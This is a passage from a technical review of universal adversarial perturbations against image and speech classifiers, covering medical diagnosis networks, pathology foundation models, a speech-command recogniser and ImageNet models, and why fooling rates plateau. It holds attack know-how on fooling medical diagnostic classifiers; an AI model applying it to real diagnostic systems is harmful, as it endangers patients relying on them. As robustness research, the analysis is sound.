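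This comparison is evidence against the usual interpretation of a plateau, that universal perturbations cannot change the remaining labels. Healthy X-rays kept their label under the perturbation from photographs, but another vector of the same length changed the label of most of them. For the VGG networks, Hirano and colleagues did not find a vector that swaps labels both ways. The one-label limit explains the level at which those attacks stopped, but not why the search found a swap on five networks and not on the other two.

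Retraining can also turn a two-way swap into a one-label attack. Hirano and colleagues repeatedly retrained Inception V3 on perturbed images, computing a new perturbation against the network each time. After five rounds, the fooling rate on X-rays had dropped from 81.7 to 46.7 percent, and the network labeled most perturbed X-rays "normal". On retinal scans, the rate fell from 70.2 to 13.1 percent, far below the one-label limit. On skin lesions, it fell only from 92.2 to 82.1 percent. The dominant label there changed from a precancerous or early cancerous condition in the third round to benign keratosis in the fourth and melanoma in the fifth, so the attacker evidently still had other labels to use after retraining blocked one.

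### Targeted attacks on COVID-19 classifiers

A targeted attack can reach a 100 percent success rate by sending every image to one label, because images that already have the target label count as successes. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, tested targeted attacks on two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" and "COVID-19". At a strength of 2 percent, the success rate on test images was between 93.9 and 100 percent for all three target labels.

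The untargeted attack on the same networks appears to level off lower, at about 86 percent on test images. Most of those images received the label "COVID-19", as they do when the attack targets that label. The two rates differ almost entirely because they are counted differently. In this study, "fooling rate" means the share of images that don't receive their true label, so if every image receives the same label, the rate is the share of images that belong to other classes.

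| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| True share of COVID-19 | 1.1% | 13.4% |
| Limit if all are labeled "COVID-19" | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Measured, smaller network | 98.5% | 87.4% |
| Measured, larger network | 97.4% | 85.7% |

The measured rates are for a strength of 2 percent and are the same under both norms. The rates were higher on training images than on test images. The class sizes alone predict a gap of about 12 points, and the measured gaps were 11 and 12 points, so overfitting can explain little of the difference. Hirano and colleagues instead attribute it to having computed the perturbations from the training images. The smaller network slightly exceeded the limit because it also misclassified at least two of the 31 COVID-19 test images.

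Some images changed class only under stronger targeted attacks. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1 percent, the smaller network still recognised almost all COVID-19 images when the target was "normal" or "pneumonia", while about half of the images in the other non-target class switched. At 2 percent, almost all COVID-19 images switched too. Someone who tested only the weaker perturbation could have concluded that universal perturbations did not affect these images.

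Similar caution applies to the skin lesion results. At a strength of 2 percent, VGG16 labeled only 40 percent of perturbed images "melanoma", compared with over 90 percent for most other networks. In the follow-up study, which used a strength of 4 percent, the rate for VGG16 was 97.6 percent.

### Pathology models that retain 12 percent accuracy

More recent work attacks foundation models, which are large networks, trained on huge image collections, that other programs use to extract features. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a simple linear classifier to a model called UNI2-h to sort microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. Without using labels, they searched for a perturbation that makes the features of each perturbed image as dissimilar as possible from those of the original.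 With changes of at most 20 per pixel value, the best-known version reduced accuracy on new images from 97.37 to 12.27 percent.

The remaining 12 percent is suspiciously close to one ninth, or 11.1 percent, the accuracy a classifier would get on nine equally common classes by giving every image the same label. One ninth is the correct comparison for the images used in the search, 100 from each class, and accuracy on the training images was 14.10 percent. Wang and colleagues don't report the class sizes of the test set, so the accuracy a single label would give there is uncertain.

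Even an exact match would not prove that one label was dominant, because random guessing among nine classes also gives 11.1 percent. The other evidence is against a single dominant label. Wang and colleagues found that the classifier's probabilities were spread over the wrong classes, without consistently peaking at any one of them. They also found that images of smooth muscle resisted the perturbation better than images of other tissue. Some of the 12 percent may therefore be muscle images that the classifier still recognised, rather than images whose true label was a dominant one.

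They attribute this resistance to the dense, uniform texture of smooth muscle, which fine-grained noise disrupts less. This fits the idea that some inputs don't respond to the perturbation better than any of the X-ray results do. But it doesn't show that muscle images are immune. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers allowed larger changes, and at the original strength it fell further when they removed two features of the search meant to help the perturbation work on other models, so the 12 percent was not a lower limit. Using more images in the search, up to the full 100,000, made no significant difference.

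Wang and colleagues also computed a separate perturbation for each tissue type. All the images each perturbation has to fool then have the same true label, so it would succeed completely by sending them all to one wrong label. Accuracy fell to 1.42 percent on the training images, which fits the counting explanation, but only to 29.80 percent on new ones. Because these perturbations carried over poorly to new images, removing the one-label limit doesn't guarantee a better attack.

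### Flat curves for per-input perturbations

Success rates can also stay flat when the attacker computes a new perturbation for every image. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested seven per-input attacks on seven networks and four medical image sets. When they raised the $\ell_\infty$ limit from 2/255 to 32/255 of the pixel range, the success rates hardly changed.

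| Networks | Attacker computes the perturbation on | Range of average success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | the network under attack | 93.1–94.1% |
| Convolutional | another network | 75.5–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | the network under attack | 99.5–100% |
| Vision transformers | another network | 91.4–92.8% |

Convolutional networks, such as VGG and ResNet, combine neighbouring pixels in small windows, while vision transformers divide the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Curl and colleagues conclude that success and perturbation size measure largely separate things. Since none of the attacks is universal, the one-label limit can't explain the flat curves.

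A more mundane explanation is that many predictions were wrong before the attack. Curl and colleagues define success as the share of images misclassified after perturbation, which includes images the network already misclassified. They used networks trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images, and they report no accuracy for unperturbed images. If all classes were equally common, a network whose answers were unrelated to the diagnosis would misclassify about 80 percent of images when there are five classes and 89 percent when there are nine. An attack that did nothing would then have a success rate similar to some of those in the table, at every strength. The success rate at strength zero would show how much of each curve comes from the attack.

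The attacks on the networks for which they were computed did have higher success rates, so they probably changed some predictions. But they had already done so at 2/255, the weakest strength tested. If those curves have a steep part, it would be below that strength.

Per-input attacks can also fail on some images because the method is crude. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), the success rate of a one-step attack on a network that evaluates CT images rose rapidly to about 75 percent as the strength parameter increased from 0.002 to 0.05. Above about 0.2, performance collapsed because the attack severely distorted the images. In the pathology experiments, a one-step attack computed separately for each image left UNI2-h with an accuracy of 67.2 percent. When Wang and colleagues instead optimised each image's perturbation over 100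 steps, accuracy on those images fell to 0.00 percent, including those of smooth muscle.

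## Speech commands: testing why one label dominates

In the ImageNet and medical experiments, universal perturbations pushed many inputs to a few labels that nobody had chosen. *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) tests three explanations for this on a network that recognises spoken commands. It also reports how often each perturbation succeeds on each class, which shows which inputs keep their labels.

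### Ten perturbations for a network with twelve labels

*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes the recordings, which are one-second clips of single words spoken into phones and laptops. Each clip is a row of 16,000 numbers between $-1$ and 1. The network assigns each clip one of twelve labels: ten commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), "unknown" for any other word, and "silence" for clips without speech.

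The system first converts each clip into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard summary of how a sound's energy is spread over the frequencies, with 40 coefficients for each of 99 short time frames. Two convolutional layers with ReLU activations and one fully connected layer then produce the logits. The network's accuracy was 85.5 percent on 4,890 test clips, about 400 per class.

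Vadillo and colleagues found perturbations with an algorithm from *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* (Vadillo and Santana, 2019). It follows the original ImageNet algorithm but keeps a change to the perturbation only if it raises the fooling rate on the whole sample. Without this condition, the rate had been highly unstable. They ran the search ten times on 100 clips per class, with at most five passes and an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.1.

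That limit is strict. A norm of 0.1 spread evenly over 16,000 numbers changes each one by about 0.0008. Warden discarded recordings whose numbers had an average size below 0.004, because they were probably too quiet to understand. The perturbations were at most a fifth as loud, measured by average size, as the quietest words in the collection.

Vadillo and colleagues define dominance in two steps. A label $a$ is an attractor for another label $i$ under the perturbation $v$ if

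$$\mathbb{P}\big(k(x+v)=a \,\big|\, k(x)=i\big) \geq \alpha,$$

that is, if at least a share $\alpha$ of the inputs with label $i$ move to $a$. A label $b$ is dominant if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(k(x+v)=b \,\big|\, k(x)\neq b\big) \geq \beta,$$

or, in an alternative version, if it is an attractor for at least a share $\zeta$ of the other labels. All three thresholds have to exceed $1/(K-1)$, the share each wrong label would receive if the inputs spread evenly over the wrong labels. With twelve labels this is 9 percent, and Vadillo and colleagues set the thresholds at one third or more.

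The table below gives the results for the ten perturbations. The last three columns show the share of fooled clips that received each label. The fooling rate in this study counts only clips that the network originally classified correctly.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate | "left" | "unknown" | "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 91% | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 35.3% | 45% | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 41.3% | 87% | 10% | 2% |
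| 4 | 38.5% | 59% | 38% | 1% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| 6 | 30.1% | 17% | 78% | 2% |
| 7 | 32.5% | 3% | 0% | 92% |
| 8 | 34.0% | 6% | 91% | 1% |
| 9 | 41.1% | 93% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 41.9% | 94% | 1% | 3% |

In nine of the ten cases, most fooled clips were classified as "left" or "unknown". Vadillo and colleagues identify dominant labels from these shares of fooled clips, a looser criterion than their formal definition. The sixth perturbation, for instance, sent 78 percent of the clips it fooled to "unknown", but those were only about a quarter of all the clips that weren't already "unknown".

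They then banned "left". The modified search ignored the boundaries of the banned label when computing a push, and rejected any push that moved a clip into that label. "Unknown" dominated for nine of the ten new perturbations and "up" for the other. When they banned both "left" and "unknown", "up" dominated seven times, "right" twice and "go" once. The average fooling rate fell from 37.9 percent without a ban to 34.9 percent with one label banned and 33.8 percent with two. Both drops from the unrestricted rate were statistically significant, but the difference between banning one label and banning two was not.

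The network therefore has a ranking of labels that can dominate, and the search moves down it when the top labels are unavailable.

### Which clips keep their labels

Clips that already had the dominant label almost never changed label. The first perturbation, for example, fooled none of the "left" clips. This is the one-label effect from the earlier sections, but it accounts for only a small part of the shortfall here.

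| Clips counted | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| All | 37.9% |
| Without the dominant labels | 41.7% |
| Without the dominant labels and "silence" | 45.0% |

Leaving out clips that already have the dominant labels raises the success rate by less than four points. More than half of the remaining clips keep their labels even when "silence", the most resistant class, is also left out. If "left" were the only label that perturbed clips received, the one-label limit would be about 91 percent, twice the best measured rate.

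The first perturbation failed on 53.7 percent of clips, and the formula for inputs that keep their labels gives an exact breakdown of these failures. "Left" clips accounted for 8.8 percentage points and "silence" clips for 8.0. The other 36.9 points came from the remaining ten labels, all of which contributed. The perturbation fooled 67 percent of "no" clips but only 39 percent of "stop" clips.

Vadillo and colleagues suggest that attacks could become more effective if they prevented dominant labels from appearing, since clips that already belong to a dominant class tend to keep their label. When they banned those labels, the attacks became less effective, because another label became dominant and perturbations toward it fooled fewer clips. Splitting the fooled clips between two labels didn't help either. The five perturbations that sent at least 87 percent of fooled clips to "left" had an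 average fooling rate of 41.8 percent, while the second and fourth perturbations, which divided them between "left" and "unknown", had rates of 35.3 and 38.5 percent. These results don't resemble the two-way swap on chest X-rays.

In the 2019 experiments, Vadillo and Santana attacked the same network with perturbations meant for only two classes. When they used 500 "yes" clips and 500 "left" clips, the best perturbation fooled the network on 71 percent of new "yes" clips and none of the "left" ones. Although half the sample were "left" clips, the search apparently did better by making the network label "yes" clips as "left" than by trying to change the labels of both classes.

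A perturbation for a single class avoids this conflict. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, computed five such perturbations for each class, at the same norm and from 1,000 clips each. On new clips, the average fooling rate was 81 percent for "go", 41 percent for "left" and 20 percent for "silence". The average over all twelve classes was about 61 percent, compared with 38 percent for the perturbations that had to work on every class.

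Giving each class its own perturbation recovers roughly 23 points, although some of the gain may come from using ten times as many clips per class. The remaining 39 points must come from differences between clips of the same class, the weakness of the search, or the low strength of the perturbations, rather than from the one-label limit or conflicts between classes.

When Vadillo and Santana scaled up the single-class perturbations, the fooling rates rose. The 38 percent in the main study is therefore the rate at one low strength and can't be treated as the level where the rate stops rising. The search is also suspect because it rejects every step that lowers the fooling rate, even temporarily, and can get stuck where no single step raises it.

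"Silence" comes closest to a class that doesn't respond. In the 2019 study, the perturbation was four to five times as loud relative to "silence" clips as to other clips, yet it fooled only 19 percent of them. Vadillo and Santana suggest that it is hard to fool a network with a little noise when the clip is already noise. But this resistance depends on the network and the perturbation. The same perturbation fooled 36 percent of "silence" clips on a second network, which was also much worse at recognising "silence" without the perturbation. In a preliminary test on the first network, perturbations computed for individual clips succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. Unless that test left out "silence", almost all "silence" clips can change label under some perturbation.

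### Do dominant labels occupy more of the input space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space. To test this, Vadillo and colleagues generated a million random clips, drawing each clip's 16,000 numbers uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The network labeled every clip "silence", a label it had given to almost none of the clips fooled by the ten perturbations.

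All of the million draws got the same label, so the other eleven labels together probably fill less than three millionths of the space. Total volume therefore can't explain why "left" was dominant. Zhang and colleagues also argue that, for images, the large-region explanation doesn't explain some of the observed behaviour.

The test is much weaker evidence about the space around real speech. A clip of uniform random numbers is very loud white noise. Its norm is about 73, which is 730 times the perturbation limit, and nearly all of the million clips had norms within 2 percent of that. They also sounded alike, so testing a million of them adds little to testing a handful. The network had also been trained to label such sounds "silence". Warden cut the examples for that class from files of background noise, some generated mathematically, and *Honk* (2017), a reimplementation of networks for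 this task, lists white noise among the samples.

Vadillo and colleagues did not match the size of their random inputs to that of real ones. Fawzi and colleagues did, and their random points received the dominant labels of image classifiers. The region for "left" could occupy a negligible share of the total volume and still border the regions of most words, so a closer test would start from real clips, add random noise of various strengths, and count how often each label appears as the clips leave their original regions.

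### Perturbations that the network recognises as a word

The second explanation concerns the perturbation itself. When Vadillo and colleagues gave the network a finished perturbation alone, as if it were an ordinary clip, the network assigned it the dominant label with high confidence. For example, it classified a perturbation that turned words into "left" as "left", even though the perturbation was far quieter than any spoken word.

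The researchers tracked three quantities during the first pass of each search: the fooling rate, the share of clips misclassified as the dominant label, and the network's confidence in that label when given the perturbation alone. The correlations among these quantities, averaged over the ten searches, were high.

| Quantities compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Fooling rate and confidence in the perturbation's label | 0.79 |
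| Fooling rate and share misclassified as the dominant label | 0.87 |
| Share misclassified as the dominant label and confidence | 0.91 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The search starts from zero and accepts only steps that increase the fooling rate, so the rate can only rise. Anything else that tends to grow during a search will correlate with it, whether or not one causes the other.

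A further experiment tests the connection directly. For a label $t$, Vadillo and colleagues looked for the perturbation that the network most confidently recognises as $t$:

$$\max_v\; p_t(v) \quad\text{with}\quad \|v\|_2 \leq 0.1,$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability the network gives to $t$ when the input is $v$ alone. They made 100 attempts per label, each starting from faint random noise and taking 100 gradient steps. The search used no speech clips and did not try to fool the network on any. They then added the results to the test clips.

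| Label the perturbation imitates | Average fooling rate | Fooled clips that receive this label |
|---|---|---|
| left | 32.6% | 96% |
| unknown | 30.3% | 95% |
| up | 25.5% | 93% |
| stop | 25.1% | 92% |
| no | 23.5% | 93% |
| right | 23.3% | 92% |
| go | 23.0% | 92% |
| down | 22.6% | 87% |
| off | 21.6% | 92% |
| on | 19.5% | 88% |
| silence | 17.9% | 84% |
| yes | 16.9% | 83% |

The perturbations that imitated "left" fooled almost as many clips as those computed from 1,200 examples in the main search. "Left" and "unknown" had significantly higher rates than all the other labels, and "up" came third. The bans had produced the same order, since "unknown" became dominant when "left" was banned, and "up" became dominant when both were banned. This agreement is the best evidence in the study, because the searches in the two experiments had different goals.

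Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the network is more sensitive to the patterns of some labels than to those of others, and that this sensitivity determines which label dominates. The experiment supports that as a description. An untargeted search favors perturbations with a high fooling rate, and patterns of "left" have one, so the search arrives at "left" without being given that label as a target. Why this network reacts so strongly to faint patterns of "left" remains unexplained.

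Whether a clip keeps its label depends on the label towards which the perturbation pushes it. Perturbations that the network classified as "go" fooled 69 percent of "no" clips, but only 11 percent of "yes" clips and 9 percent of "stop" clips. The "yes" clips were easier to fool with perturbations classified as "left", which fooled 43 percent of them at the same norm. "No" and "go" share a vowel, and perturbations classified as either word fooled about 70 percent of the clips of the other.

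This pattern fits the simple model from the section on curved boundaries, in which a perturbation raises one label's logit by about the same amount for every input. A "no" clip presumably starts with a fairly high logit for "go" and needs only a small rise to change label, while a "stop" clip needs a larger rise than the perturbation gives it at this strength. Vadillo and colleagues don't report logits, so their results don't show whether the rise is similar for both words.

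The speech commands study describes its findings as consistent with those of another paper. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* argues that images act like noise relative to the features of a universal perturbation. However, the fooling rate on speech commands was 38 percent, so for most clips the original audio still influenced the prediction more than the perturbation did.

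These results come from one small network, but limited evidence suggests that its preference for "left" is not an accident of its weights. Vadillo and Santana's second network had the same architecture but different weights, and its MFCCs were computed differently. Their best perturbation for all classes fooled the first network on 46.6 percent of clips and the second on 38.7 percent, and practically no "left" clips changed label on either. On medical images, by contrast, the dominant label often differed between networks. The two speech networks share an architecture and learned the same task, so their agreement doesn't show that a larger speech recogniser would also favour "left".

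### Shared directions in sound

The last explanation, from the ImageNet experiments, is that the boundaries near different inputs share a few directions. Vadillo and colleagues repeated the singular value analysis with perturbations computed for individual clips, for the waveform, its spectrogram (the strength of each frequency over time) and the MFCCs.

In the waveform, the singular values declined almost linearly, much as they did for random vectors, so there was no sign of a small subspace. Yet the ten universal perturbations were also waveforms, and they worked. Universal perturbations can therefore exist without a rapid decline of the singular values in input space.

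One possible reason is that waveforms can be perpendicular and still sound the same. Two tones of the same frequency that are a quarter of a cycle apart have an inner product of about zero. If the network responds mainly to frequency, a list of waveform directions would not show shared sensitivity.

In the spectrogram and the MFCCs, the singular values did decline quickly. As a control, Vadillo and colleagues added random noise to the waveforms and measured the resulting changes in the MFCCs. The singular values of those changes fell even faster than those for the adversarial perturbations. The conversion to MFCCs makes the effects of many different waveforms look alike, so a fast decline is not by itself evidence about decision boundaries. They recognised this problem and went on to test whether the leading directions fool the network.

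They combined the first $N$ singular vectors with random weights, scaled the sum to norms up to 200 with either sign, and added it directly to the MFCCs. They averaged the results over 100 such vectors for each $N$. At a norm of 100, the averages were as follows.

| Source of the singular vectors | $N$ | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations | up to 100 | about 48% |
| Random noise | up to 100 | about 17% |
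| Adversarial perturbations | 500 | about 18% |

The gap between 48 and 17 percent is good evidence that the leading directions matter for classification. But a vector of norm 100 spread evenly over 500 directions has a component of norm only about 32 within the first 50, so the low rate for $N=500$ doesn't show that the later directions are useless.

The vectors were also less varied than "random" suggests. Vadillo and colleagues drew all the weights between 0 and 1, so none was negative. For large $N$, every vector drawn this way is about 30 degrees from the vector with equal weights, and any two are only about 41 degrees apart. The 100 trials for each $N$ and sign therefore covered one narrow part of the subspace.

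Vadillo and colleagues chose 100 as the reference norm because it was the median change that their universal perturbations caused in the MFCCs. Those perturbations fooled 38 percent of clips, fewer than the random combinations did. On ImageNet, the universal perturbations fooled more inputs than the random combinations. The speech comparison is uneven because changing the MFCCs directly allows changes that no quiet waveform would produce. A fixed waveform also changes the MFCCs of different clips by different amounts. Even so, the speech result is another reason to doubt that 38 percent is close to the highest rate a universal perturbation can achieve.

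This sweep keeps the direction fixed, but Vadillo and colleagues discuss the rates only at a norm of 100 and don't address whether they level off between 100 and 200. The earlier derivation for strong perturbations in ReLU networks applies here because the vectors enter the network directly and aren't clipped afterwards. Each label accounts for 6 to 10 percent of the correctly classified audio clips, so unless two labels tie, the fooling rate must approach a value between 90 and 94 percent as the norm grows. A flat stretch at 50 or 60 percent would therefore be temporary, though it could extend well past a norm of 200.

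Individual singular vectors did better than the random combinations. At a norm of 100, each of the first 50 fooled 56.3 percent of clips on average, compared with 18.7 percent for the first 50 from the random-noise control. The labels of the fooled clips were also far more concentrated on "left" and "unknown":

| | Adversarial perturbations | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors sending over 50% of fooled clips to the two labels | 42 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
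| Vectors sending more than a higher share to them | 31 of 50 (over 80%) | 1 of 50 (over 70%) |

Vadillo and colleagues infer that the search for universal perturbations keeps reaching the same labels because it exploits these shared directions. This is plausible but untested, since they don't report how much of the ten perturbations' effect lies along the leading vectors. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the singular vectors come from perturbations that push each clip across its nearest boundary. If that boundary usually belongs to "left" or "unknown", the vectors will lead to those labels. Counting the labels that the individual perturbations produced would show how often the nearest boundary belongs to either one.

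The 50 singular vectors are mutually perpendicular, yet most of them send clips mainly to the same two labels. A dominant label therefore doesn't imply a single dominant direction, though the usual explanation of the plateau conflates the two. A clip that keeps its label along one of these directions may still become "left" along another.

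## Does the image or the perturbation decide the output?

When given a perturbation alone, the speech network recognised the same word as it did in clips with that perturbation added. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with photographs. They conclude that the network responds mainly to the features of a universal perturbation, and that "images behave like noise" to it. On this account, an image keeps its label either because it already had the label that the perturbation produces or because its own features outweigh the added ones. A stronger perturbation should eventually change the label in the second case, whereas the dominant-direction explanation implies that extra strength would not.

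### Comparing three sets of logits

The method of Zhang and colleagues has three steps. They give the network an image $a$, a perturbation $b$ and their sum $c=a+b$ as separate inputs. They record all the logits for each, which gives three lists $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$ of 1,000 numbers for an ImageNet network. Then they compute how strongly $L_c$ correlates with each of the other two lists, using the Pearson correlation

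$$r(L_a,L_c)=\frac{\sum_i (L_{a,i}-\bar L_a)(L_{c,i}-\bar L_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (L_{a,i}-\bar L_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (L_{c,i}-\bar L_c)^2}},$$

where a bar marks the average of a list. The result is 1 if one list is an exact rising linear function of the other and 0 if there is no linear relation. Whichever input has the higher correlation with the sum counts as dominant.

For example, suppose a network has three labels, "cat", "dog" and "bird", and gives a picture logits of 5, 1 and 3. It gives a perturbation alone logits of 0, 0 and 1 per unit of strength. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that adding the perturbation to the picture adds their logits, as in a linear network without biases.

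| Strength | Logits of the sum | Label | Correlation with the picture | Correlation with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1, 4 | cat | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5, 1, 6 | bird | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 5, 1, 12 | bird | 0.36 | 0.93 |

The label changes at a strength of 2, but the perturbation only becomes dominant by this measure at about 3.5. In between, the network predicts "bird" although its logits still correlate more strongly with the image's logits than with the perturbation's. This can happen because the label depends only on the highest logit, while the correlation takes all of them into account.

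To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues summed each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and gave the results to VGG19. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96 percent of the time. For the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a label that neither photograph had, so neither one decided the label alone.

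Zhang and colleagues then replaced one photograph with a perturbation. Moderate random noise barely changed the logits, and those of the image and the sum had a correlation of 0.91. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the image. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, but less strongly. With a per-input perturbation, the image remained dominant even though the predicted label changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that a per-input perturbation forms features only in combination with the image it was made for. The main text shows these comparisons for one randomly chosen image, and the supplement shows more. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state the conclusion more boldly in the title of a workshop version, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not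 Bugs, They are Features*.

If images are only background noise for the perturbation, it shouldn't matter which ones the attacker uses. As further support, they computed targeted perturbations from three collections of photographs unrelated to the network's training. On VGG16, these had targeted success rates between 73.4 and 75.1 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for perturbations computed from ImageNet photographs.

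However, searches that used plain white images or random noise instead of photographs gave worse results. In their 2021 study of untargeted perturbations, Zhang and colleagues report an average fooling rate over five networks of 68 percent when the search used random noise, and 84 percent when it used artificial patchworks that imitate the smooth areas and varied detail of photographs. Apparently, a perturbation has to override the kind of content found in photographs, so the search needs images with such content.

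### The unplanned target of an untargeted attack

The 2021 study treats the dominant label as the perturbation's target, although nobody chose it. On VGG16, an untargeted perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10 had a fooling rate of 97.4 percent, and the network labeled 90.1 percent of all perturbed images "brain coral". By subtraction, about 7.4 percent of images received another new label and 2.6 percent kept their old one. When the network was given only the perturbation, the labels with the highest logits were almost exactly those with the highest average logits over the perturbed images.

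Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to real photographs, the kind of test the speech study lacked. The noise changed the labels of 42.7 percent of the photographs, but only 0.1 percent of all photographs became "brain coral", no more than expected by chance among 1,000 labels. This makes it unlikely that "brain coral" is dominant because its region surrounds most photographs. When the researchers computed the perturbation from images of a single class, the dominant label depended on the class.

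The perturbation gradually outweighs the image as the input passes through the network. Zhang and colleagues compared the average activity in each layer for 100 random images, using cosine similarity. The response to a perturbed image resembled the response to the clean image in the first few layers, but in most later layers it was much closer to the response to the perturbation alone.

They also tracked the logits at each step of the search for a perturbation. While the fooling rate rose, the logits of perturbed images became more like those of the perturbation and less like those of the clean images. As with the speech commands, this is weak evidence that one change causes the other, because many quantities change together during a search.

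A more direct test is to search for perturbations that influence the output as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues did this by maximising the similarity between the logits of the perturbation and those of the perturbed images. On four of five networks, the fooling rate was lower than when they minimised the similarity between perturbed and clean images. On ResNet152, for instance, it was 80.2 instead of 90.2 percent. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, pursued the same goal and reached 94.2 percent on ResNet152, so the lower rate is more likely due to the details of the search than to domination not being the best way to fool a network.

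### Perturbations that decide almost every label

Ye and colleagues looked for a pattern $\delta$ that makes the image irrelevant:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(\delta)\quad\text{for every image } x,$$

where $f$ gives the logits. They measure success by the dominance ratio, the share of perturbed images that receive the label the network gives to the pattern alone. Their best pattern for VGG19, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, turned 92.9 percent of test images into "common iguana" and had a fooling rate of 97.5 percent.

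VGG16 had no fixed dominant label. Ye and colleagues computed patterns for it from three sets of images, at the same strength:

| Images used in the search | Dominant label | Dominance ratio | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | sock | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| COCO, another photograph collection | church | 85.2% | 97.4% |
| Computer-generated | brain coral | 85.8% | 95.4% |

Each pattern determined the label of about 85 percent of images, and the fooling rates were similar. The network therefore has at least three possible dominant labels. If the plateau depended on a weakness specific to one of these labels, the fooling rates would probably differ more.

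The clearest example of a plateau caused by how fooling is counted comes from Ye and colleagues. They kept the convolutional layers of VGG19 fixed and retrained its final layers to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. They then added the perturbation they had computed for the original ImageNet network. The retrained network labeled 99.99 percent of the perturbed pictures "frog", and the fooling rate was 89.47 percent, just under the one-label limit of 90 percent for ten equally common labels. The perturbation already decided practically every output, so a stronger one that produced the same label could have raised the fooling rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

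But perturbations can also have high fooling rates without pushing most images to the same label. With Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original algorithm, 77.8 percent of images changed label on VGG19, but the most common label covered only 15.7 percent of perturbed images. For NAG, a method that trains a second network to generate perturbations, the figures were 83.8 and 1.6 percent.

### FG-UAP and neural collapse

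In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) search for a perturbation that makes the features in the layer just before the logits as dissimilar as possible from those of the clean image. On all nine networks they tested, the most common label among perturbed images was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone, though the share of images with that label varied a great deal between networks.

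| Network | Fooling rate | Share of images with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% |

The three DeiT networks are vision transformers and the others are convolutional. AlexNet and VGG19 have the same fooling rate, although the most common label covers about a third of the images on AlexNet and nearly all of them on VGG19. Across the nine networks, the correlation between the fooling rate and the share of images given the most common label is only about 0.02. On AlexNet, the five most common labels together cover 61 percent of the perturbed images, so more than a third of all images changed to some less common label. The fooling rate can evidently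 level off at a high value without a strong dominant label.

Ye, Cheng and Huang explain the existence of universal perturbations by neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many networks. In the layer before the logits, the features of images from the same class bunch together around the average for that class. If $h$ is the feature list of an image and $\mu_c$ the average for its class, the average of

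$$(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$$

over all images shrinks towards zero. A perturbation that moves one photograph of a sock across a boundary is then likely to move other photographs of socks across it too.

They report that the bunching became even stronger after they added the perturbation and grouped the images by their new labels. They also reduced the search sample from 50,000 images to one per class, and the fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point on each of six networks. This fits their explanation, because one image represents its class well if the others have nearly the same features.

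But bunching within a class doesn't explain why the same perturbation works on socks, dogs and lorries. Their search reached a fooling rate of 97.2 percent on VGG16 using only 32 images, which they rotated and flipped to add variety, so at least 968 of the 1,000 classes had no image in the sample. The perturbation must therefore depend on something that images of different classes have in common, and neural collapse as they define it concerns only images of the same class.

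### Which images should remain

The feature account can be tested, because it predicts that the fooling rate keeps rising, perhaps slowly, until the only images not fooled are those that already had the perturbation's label. This follows from the simple model in the section on curved boundaries, where an image changes its label once the perturbation has removed its old label's lead over the favoured one. Here $D(x)$ is again the lead in the clean image, and $g(x,s)$ is the reduction in that lead at strength $s$, which may now differ between images. In the three-label example, the reduction equals the strength, so a picture with logits of 15, 1 and 3 has a lead of 12 and is classified as a bird once the strength exceeds 12. A picture with logits of 3, 1 and 5 is classified as a bird from the start and stays one at every strength. The earlier derivation for very strong perturbations also leaves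 only such images unfooled, but it doesn't show whether a network reaches that point at a strength anyone would use.

An image can keep its label because its lead is large or because the perturbation barely reduces that lead. "The image's features outweigh the perturbation" could describe either case, but it fits only the first well. If $g$ stays small for some images at every strength, those images hardly respond to the perturbation, as the dominant-direction explanation says.

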